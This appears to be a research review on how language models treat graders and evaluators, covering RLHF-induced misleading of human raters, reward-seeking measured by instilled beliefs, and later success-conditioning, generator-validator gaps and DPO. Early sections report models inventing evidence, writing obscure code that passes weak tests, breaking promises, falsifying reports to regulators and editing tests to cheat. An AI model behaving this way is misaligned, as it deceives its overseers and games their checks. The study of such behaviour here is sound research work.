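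*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered language models' answers while the models were writing them. In all 19 models, the text after the change became more surprising, as measured by the probabilities the models gave it. Yet almost none reported tampering, and those that mentioned something odd blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. This only loosely resembles the SmartVault, because an unexpected word can raise surprise without the model representing its cause.

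Researchers have had more success with secrets that they planted themselves. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, an AI auditor had to guess what another model had learned to hide, and many techniques improved its guesses. One of the best was to write the first words of the other model's reply and let that model continue. The researchers could check every guess because they knew the secret, but nobody would know the right answer in the SmartVault.

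### Convincing answers that are no more correct

The human simulator is hypothetical, but researchers have measured whether ordinary training makes language models better at misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which are weak by today's standards. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right.

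For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on users' comparisons of chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming problems, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

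| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted is more informative, because the researchers calculated it on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so they didn't put in less effort.

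The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

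When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The result doesn't show that the models aimed to mislead anyone. A program that passed two simple tests earned full reward whether or not it was correct, so training would have favoured such programs even if the model represented nothing about evaluators.

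The researchers also tried a probing method that had detected planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own models. The models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, or the probe may have targeted the wrong thing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model is acting on its beliefs about a grader by changing those beliefs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

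They fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They did this instead of putting the claim in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to copy.

Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. In one, the grader $G$ favours some feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, favours its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

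$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The researchers first tested choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late in training, whichever party the grader disagreed with. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

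They then tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the study, reports how often the models broke their promise.

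| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents. So documents describing a grader that rewards finishing had little effect, while those describing a grader that rewards honesty had a large one. The late version could keep a promise, but whether it did depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

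To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always correctly identified which party the model favoured. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because it had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the other models had learned theirs.

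They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one style feature was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

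### From sensitivity to motive

The o3 results count against the forecast that Turner and Shah shared, at least for models without safety training. Late in the run, what the grader would reward influenced the model's behaviour more than what users or developers wanted. But Turner's argument is about an actor whose only goal is a high grade, and a model with a large grader gap could also have other goals. The study covers a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning could have had unintended effects on the models.

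The promise-breaking model deceived the supervisor to give the grader what the documents described, so it wasn't fooling its grader either. Redwood's models come closer to Turner's scenario, because they passed tests without doing the work the tests were supposed to check. These results suggest that the tendencies to please graders and to exploit their errors can increase together, but they don't show that either inevitably leads to the other.

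The measure can't show why a model seeks reward. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or seek one to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both kinds of model would behave alike under supervision, but one protecting another goal would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect it.

Evidence from inside models may eventually help answer this question. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These findings don't establish the model's ultimate goal.

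In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use a model's sensitivity to its evaluator. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it. A label in each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When tested with a label it had never seen, describing a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

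However, three of the nine training runs failed. Honest answers also already earned more whenever agreement was worth less than 1 point, so the model didn't have to learn honesty from bad feedback alone. The method deliberately makes a model's honesty depend on what it believes about its evaluator, and when the label described a more easily swayed evaluator, the same models went back to accepting more wrong answers.

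## Can a predictor become a good agent by being conditioned on success?

The failures in the last few sections all involve a separate evaluator that can misjudge or that a policy can exploit, so one way to avoid them might be to do without one. Engineers can train a single predictor on records of agents' actions and their outcomes, use it to find which action usually accompanies a good outcome, and have the agent take that action. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up the rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Language-model developers use a version of it when they sample many answers from a model and fine-tune it on the correct ones.

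### Asking for a good outcome

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats recorded games as sequences, much like text. Each step lists the return still to come (the total of all later rewards), then the situation, then the action. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the action. To play a new game, the operator enters a desired return, and the network outputs an action that tended to go with that return in the recorded games. The program subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive.

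Conditioning on success can produce an agent that performs better than the ones it learned from. Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks through a small map, with a penalty for every step before the goal. When they conditioned it on the highest return available from each place, the network combined direct stretches of different walks into shortest paths.

The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading method that learns a value function. Across four Atari games, it beat that method on two, roughly matched it on one and did much worse on the other. The transformer itself may not matter much. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a far smaller network that also conditions on returns does about as well on most of the walking and running tasks. Researchers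 are still extending the approach, as in *DT-JEPA* (2026).

*Control as inference* gives the idea a probabilistic form. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ is zero or negative, so a reward of 0 makes it certain and a reward of −1 gives 37%. The agent then assumes that every answer is yes and works out what it must have done. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, becomes

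$$p(\tau \mid \text{all optimal}) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\, e^{\sum_t r_t}$$

If two routes are equally likely beforehand and their total rewards are −1 and −3, the better one ends up with a probability of 88%. The best policy under the RLHF objective has the same form, with the frozen copy of the language model in place of $p(\tau)$.

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, merges prediction and evaluation more thoroughly. An active-inference taxi would have no reward. Its world model would be biased towards predicting that it reaches the airport on time, and it would act to make that prediction come true. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put the goal. Control as inference keeps an accurate world model and adds the goal separately, while active inference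 builds the goal into the model's expectations. An agent using the usual form of active inference has the advantage of seeking out informative observations, whereas one using control as inference explores only at random. The drawback is that an engineer who inspects the active-inference model may find it harder to separate its forecasts from its goals.

### The best first card gets a probability of 1/3

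*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so the best strategy is to play them. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because most of them later play a heart and lose. Those who start with a heart win half the time. One in three winners therefore started with a diamond. An agent that conditions on winning and copies this proportion plays a diamond first with probability 1/3, which is less often than the random players did.

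If the agent played a diamond first, it would go on to win, because the only winning continuation is two more diamonds and an agent conditioned on winning always plays them. It undervalues the first diamond because the predictor's estimate is based on less competent players choosing the other cards. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. Even a perfect predictor has this problem, since 1/3 is the correct answer to the question about past players.

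The remedy is to let the agent play, keep the games it wins and retrain the predictor on those. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success under the current policy, then rescales:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\; P_{k}(\text{success} \mid s, a)$$

In the agent's own games, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds in favour of the diamond.

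| Player | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in the limit. The theorem requires a finite number of situations, actions and steps, an all-or-nothing reward at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. It also assumes that the predictor fits each round's data exactly. The requirement on the starting policy is easy to break by accident. If the agent always took the most likely first card instead of sampling, it would play a heart every time, its winning games would contain no diamonds, and retraining would never correct the mistake.

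They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. A small Decision Transformer was trained on all 255,168 possible games and then played against a random opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Moving first, it averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83, with nearly all of the gain in the first round. The results are stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence. The researchers measured incoherence by how far conditioning on victory changed the model's choices, and it fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only implies that incoherence vanishes eventually, but it doesn't show that less incoherence caused the better play.

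### A trader who mistakes a guess for a tip

A predictor can also be wrong about the past. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, an expert trader has private information about whether a stock will rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so they always make a profit. A predictor learns from the trades and the profits but never sees the private information. It correctly learns that the expert buys half the time and that every trade makes a profit.

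Now the predictor has to trade with no information about what the stock will do, so it picks "buy" at random. Its next prediction takes that purchase as given, and in all its data the stock rose after a purchase. It therefore predicts a profit with certainty, when the real chance is one half. It would predict a profit just as confidently if it had picked "sell".

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse such errors as *auto-suggestive delusions*. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. Someone watching the expert should update on both:

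$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is the evidence that the expert's choice gives about $\theta$. When the agent makes the choice itself, without knowing $\theta$, that factor must be left out. In causal inference terms, the agent's own action is an intervention, so the agent can learn from the action's effects but not from having chosen it. The delusion doesn't arise if the agent can see $\theta$ or if its observations reveal it.

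Language models may make the same mistake when they write. A model asked who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell". It then has to continue a text that contains that name, and in ordinary text a person who names an author usually knows who wrote the paper. So the model continues as though its guess were known to be correct.

Retraining on the agent's own trades helps because its guesses are unrelated to how the stock will move. The new records show a profit after only half of the purchases, so a predictor trained on them will give a purchase a 50% chance of making a profit. For this to work, the outcomes must be real, and the hidden fact must vary independently of the agent's choice. A predictor that supplied its own outcomes would record a profit every time and learn nothing. Ortega and colleagues proposed a different remedy which, unlike retraining, requires an expert who knows the hidden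 fact to correct the model during training.

The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five changed, and the experts in the data always knew all of them. The trained model therefore treated its own flips of the last five switches as evidence that the lock was about to open. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as a KL divergence from the correct prediction, and it fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after retraining. For comparison, being certain of an event that really has a 25% chance gives a divergence of 1.39, and being certain of one with an 84% chance gives about 0.18. Retraining made the model's forecasts more realistic, but its success rate at opening padlocks only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the code.

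Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning a predictor on a good outcome can itself cause a delusion. A predictor conditioned on making a profit will assign a higher probability to anything that makes profits likely, such as a rise in the stock's price, even though wanting the price to rise is not evidence that it will.

### Counting on luck

The same thing happens with chance events that nobody could know about. In a small gamble from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Suppose the recorded players chose between them equally often. Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. An agent that asks for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

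$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

even though a sure 1 was available. Among the records it copies, the gamble never lost. More recordings of the same players wouldn't change the proportions.

Levine traces this optimism to what the conditioning is allowed to change. Assuming that every step was optimal changes the agent's beliefs about its actions, as intended, but it also changes its beliefs about how the world will respond. The value of an action then comes out as

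$$Q(s,a) = r + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad Q(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Suppose a risky action leads with equal chances to a situation worth 0 or one worth −10, and a safe action leads to one worth −1. Neither action gives an immediate reward. The risky action is worth −0.7 under the left-hand formula, so the agent prefers it to the safe one. Once it assumes success, the agent also puts the chance of the good outcome at over 99.99%, as though it could control which outcome occurs. The risky action is worth −5 under the right-hand formula.

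Levine corrects this by holding the world's dynamics fixed and letting the inference adjust only the actions. This gives the right-hand formula, which is a version of the Bellman equation, along with a bonus for keeping actions varied. The correction works, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the merger attractive. The agent now has an accurate world model and a separate value function, instead of just a predictor conditioned on success.

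Paster and colleagues keep the conditioning but change the outcome the agent is conditioned on. They prove that an agent can reliably reach a goal by conditioning on it only if knowing that the goal was reached reveals nothing about the luck along the way. The average return of everyone who played the same way meets this condition, unlike a single game's return. Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded games into groups whose membership gives no clue to the chance events, and conditions on each group's average return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for a Decision Transformer and 70% for a method with a value function. An average return over similar play is much like a value estimate, so ESPER also relies on a form of evaluation.

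Most early tests could not have revealed the problem because, as Paster and colleagues note, the standard Atari and simulated walking tasks involve little or no chance.

### When does retraining work?

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, even when chance affects outcomes, provided that "success" means what the engineers want. In the gamble example, an agent that keeps playing and retraining on returns of 1 gambles 1/3 of the time, then 1/5, then 1/9, and its average return rises from −0.17 to 0.3 to 0.61. But if there is also a wilder gamble that pays 5 half the time and loses 15 otherwise, defining success as a return of 5 makes the agent take that gamble every time, for an average of −5. Retraining can't help, because every recorded return of 5 came from the wilder gamble.

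Raising the threshold for success can help, up to a point. In one of Russo's examples, 99 options have rewards that vary widely around an average of 0.5, and one option reliably gives about 0.9. Raising the threshold at first helps to single out the reliable option. If it goes too high, only the volatile options ever reach it, and performance falls below where it started. One safe way to handle graded rewards between 0 and 1 is to label each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its reward, because conditioning on these labels improves the average reward.

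The guarantee says nothing about speed. Suppose one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the players choose between them equally often. Conditioning on success moves the better option's probability from 50% to 50.5%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. It would take about 110 rounds to reach 90%. Russo relates the improvement to how much the choice of action matters. If $V$ is the chance of success from a situation before conditioning and $V_+$ the chance afterwards, then

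$$\frac{V_+ - V}{V} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

For the first card in the three-card game, the right-hand side is 1/9. The actual improvement, from 3/8 to 2/3, is larger because the later choices improve too. Another obstacle is that a good action may never appear in the data if the starting policy takes it only once in a million attempts. Russo warns that repeated conditioning can stall because nothing forces the agent to explore.

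If engineers collect fresh attempts after every small update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm. So fixing a conditioned predictor's errors more or less means training it by reinforcement learning. Something outside the predictor still has to determine which attempts count as successes. If that is a reward model, the agent will learn to imitate the kinds of attempts that the reward model scores too highly.

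Douglas and colleagues suggest that some of these errors might be worth keeping. Developers could train a model to simulate capable agents that are mistaken about what they can control, which would make those agents less dangerous. This would be hard to maintain, because the training that makes such a model more useful also tends to remove its mistakes.

### Evidence from language models

A language model writing an answer alone faces no chance events, since each token it picks joins the text. Chance matters once the model interacts with people or tools. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work, and later studies mainly address whether models treat their own output as evidence.

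Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. The researchers then planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each update regardless of whether the previous total was right. A predictor should behave this way, because a writer who has made many mistakes will probably make more. Larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering were not affected, which fits the theory, since developers typically train them by reinforcement learning on their own output. But reasoning also lets these models work through each sum afresh, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

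*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. The researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in its own voice, saying that it had looked again and that a different move was correct. The sentence contained no new information about the grid. When the probability of the agent's original choice had been below 70%, it switched every time. When the probability had been at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. These switches don't prove that the agent was deluded, because following the latest conclusion in one's own reasoning is usually sensible.

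A model would have to recognise its own guesses before it could discount them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how confidently models predict the next token when reading their own answers and when reading other models' answers to the same questions. A 70-billion-parameter model with only pretraining showed almost no difference, as the theory of delusions assumes. After further training as an assistant, it was clearly more confident on its own text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any reinforcement learning, so a model doesn't need to train on its own output to acquire it.

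However, a model could recognise that it guessed a name and still not discount the guess. If reading its own words makes it more confident, it might be more likely to stand by "Maxwell". A direct test would compare how strongly a model believes a name it has just picked at random with how strongly it believes the same name from someone who had read the paper.

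## What happens when one model both acts and judges?

A predictor conditioned on success has no separate judge to exploit. Engineers can also remove the separate judge by having one network write an answer in response to one prompt and grade it in response to another. The two roles can still disagree, even though they share weights. For example, a language model may give an answer and then call it wrong in a new conversation. The *generator-validator gap* is the difference between the answers a model produces and the answers it endorses as a judge.

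In most measurements, models judge answers better than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that researchers use one name for several gaps. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. For example, a model may accept that Canberra is the capital of Australia but answer "Sydney" to an open question. A *computational* gap arises because some solutions are much harder to find than to check. For example, multiplying two large primes is much faster than recovering them from their product. There is also an *aesthetic* gap, as when a reader recognises a great poem but couldn't write one. Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because researchers can trace a fact to the sentences the model learned it from.

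### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

The gap between what a model writes and what it accepts is hard to measure, because a low probability of writing an answer doesn't show that the model would reject it. A model asked to name a noble gas, for example, will write "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although a good validator should accept both.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction from the behaviour of an ideal agent. The agent is unsure which answers are correct, and it uses the same beliefs to produce answers and to judge them. When it needs an answer, it draws a list of correct answers according to those beliefs and picks one from the list. If asked for an incorrect answer, it picks one that is not on the list.

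Let $p_V(y)$ be the probability that the list includes answer $y$, which is also how strongly the validator endorses $y$. Let $a(y)$ be the average probability of picking $y$ when it is on the list, and $b(y)$ the average probability of picking it as an incorrect answer when it isn't. The agent writes $y$ as a correct answer with probability $p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$, and as an incorrect one with probability $p_{G'}(y) = (1-p_V(y))\,b(y)$. Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

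$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

If an answer's popularity affects both choices equally, the last factor is 1, and the ratio of the two writing probabilities gives the validator's odds. Suppose a model behaves as follows:

| Answer | Written as a noble gas | Written as something that isn't one | Ratio | Implied endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.4% | 100 | 99% |
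| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 99% |
| Hydrogen | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |

The model writes hydrogen 20 times as often as oganesson, but the ratio puts them in the right order. Nobody can measure the last factor directly, and it may not be 1. People who have to give a wrong answer often choose a tempting one, and models may do the same.

Part of the apparent gap between generator and validator comes from how common an answer's text is. For one untrained model on instruction-following tasks, dividing the probability of an answer given the prompt by its probability without any prompt raised the chance that a correct answer outranked an incorrect one from 57.5% to 81.0%. On Python problems, the same correction separated correct programs from incorrect ones better, but it lowered the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores from 0.34 to 0.22.

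### Recognition before recall

To see how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The training text contained only statements, with ten paraphrases of each fact. The researchers then tested the models with open questions and with true and false candidate answers.

In every model family, verification improved before generation. At some stages, models judged candidate answers well above chance but could almost never produce the correct one. A model can choose between yes and no from a weak association, but it has to get every token right to write an unfamiliar name. The gap usually closed with more training, though one small model kept it throughout. Engineers could not have spotted the gap from the training loss, which can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

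When training moved on to unrelated facts, generation collapsed but verification declined more slowly. When training replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to giving the new answer, but as judges they endorsed both the new answer and the old one, so a validator in this state can't catch an outdated answer. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models. With little reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for 50% of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice proposes the right score for a game and Bob a wrong one. If the model's two judgements are independent, it will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10% and neither 18%. The gap remained with more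 reasoning but closed for facts with more coverage on the web. The models recalled and recognised recent share prices about equally well, but the gap never fully closed for winning lottery numbers, which few web pages discuss.

### Does the gap grow as models improve?

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *UQ* that the gap between how well models judge answers and how well they produce them was wider for more capable models. They tested this on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy.

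These two percentages aren't really comparable. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no judgements right, and on hard questions a validator that rejects every answer does even better. In the paper's main comparison of validators, only about 13% of the answers were correct, so rejecting everything would have been about 87% accurate, which is better than any of the validators did.

Comparing how often a validator accepts correct and incorrect answers is more informative, and these rates can be calculated from the published figures. With a simple prompt, o3-mini accepted 97% of the correct answers but also 87% of the wrong ones. The stronger o3 accepted 78% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Judging improved with capability, but wrong answers were so common that only 21% of the answers o3 accepted were correct. The most precise validator combined two models and several rounds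 of checks. Of the answers it accepted, 40% were correct, but it rejected three-quarters of all the correct answers.

Nie and colleagues also used a validator to screen answers to unsolved Stack Exchange questions. People checked 91 of the 144 answers that passed and approved ten. Many of the others cited references that don't exist.

For facts, the gap seems to shrink instead as models become more capable. Davidson and colleagues found wider gaps in the smaller versions of commercial models. The results are compatible if a gap opens when a model can judge answers it can't yet produce, and closes once it can do both. Nie and colleagues tested models from early 2025, now several generations old, on questions those models mostly couldn't answer. Checking isn't always easier than answering. If the answer is a single number, a model may have to solve the whole problem to check it.

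With simple prompts, the models also overrated their own answers and often those of other models from the same developer. A small gap therefore doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistake in both roles has no gap.

### Training a generator towards its own validator

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order when generating as when validating. Each training example contained two answers to the same prompt that the validator scored differently. Training raised the generator's frequency-corrected score for the answer the validator favoured, relative to the other. Some answers also had correctness labels, and the researchers trained both roles directly on these.

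With a 31-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the chance that a correct program outranked an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, and the correlation between the two roles' scores rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The labels explain part of the improvement, since training on them alone reached 85%. For a 9-billion-parameter model, training on the labels alone did better than the new method, reaching 94% compared with 89%.

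The validators stayed as accurate as before or improved, so the method didn't produce agreement by making them worse. Its main weakness is that the tests used a fixed set of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues don't show that the trained models' own answers would improve, which is what users would notice.

### Neurons that track the chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked inside a language model for the ability to judge. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction, and the researchers call these *value neurons*. Other neurons, which they call *dopamine neurons*, tracked how much each new paragraph changed the chance of success. The name comes from brain cells that signal whether a reward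 is better or worse than expected. The two groups resemble a critic's estimate and its prediction error at each step.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers also tested factual recall in one layer, where zeroing the value neurons changed the score by less than four points.

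The damage would look the same whether the model consults an internal critic as it works or these neurons carry something else that reasoning depends on. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. The predictions made before the model began its answer were also only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, questions that a model went on to answer correctly had a higher predicted value than questions it got wrong 67% of the time, compared with 62% for a guess based on the question's length.

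The signal still had some practical use. When a model proposed four possible next steps and a network reading its dopamine neurons chose among them, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. At least some models therefore contain information about their own progress that they don't fully use when they write.

### A policy that contains its own reward model

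Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the policy and the reward model more completely. It starts from the best policy under the RLHF objective, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid c)\, e^{R(c,o)/\beta}$. If $Z(c)$ is the sum of this expression over all answers to prompt $c$, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(c,o) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(o \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

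The first term is the policy's *implicit reward* for an answer. It measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The second term would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The preference formula for reward models depends only on the difference between two scores, so this term cancels. For a preferred answer $o^+$ and a rejected answer $o^-$, the loss becomes

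$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(o^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(o^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^- \mid c)}\right)$$

Training on this loss requires no reinforcement learning.

Even with this identity, the policy can favour an answer with a lower implicit reward. In the earlier example of the RLHF objective, the best policy chose answer A 77% of the time, although B's reward was one point higher, because the frozen copy strongly favoured A. That policy's implicit rewards are about −0.16 for A and 0.84 for B, which preserves the one-point difference. The same weights therefore rank B higher by implicit reward but A higher by probability.

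### Why the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models trained on preferences gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, four models scored 40–42%, worse than guessing. One reason is that people often prefer the longer answer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53–54%. Perfect training would typically have brought the unadjusted scores above 90%.

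These models are now old, but the explanation lies in the loss, which engineers still use. Suppose the frozen copy makes the rejected answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the preferred one. That isn't unusual for texts hundreds of tokens long. When training starts, the policy is identical to the copy, both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training brings the loss down to 0.4, the rejected answer is only 18 times as likely as the preferred one. The policy has moved a long way in the right direction, but its ranking is still wrong. In general, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls to

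$$-\log \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^+ \mid c)}$$

This is 0.31 in the example, where $k$ is 10, and would be 0.007 if $k$ were 50. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. By the time its loss on new data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs.

A chatbot that ranks texts wrongly can still be good, because it writes only answers to which it assigns a fairly high probability, and users won't notice how it ranks two texts it would never write. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in their training runs, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred, but later it kept rising while that share fell. The rankings matter more if engineers use a policy's own probabilities to judge answers.

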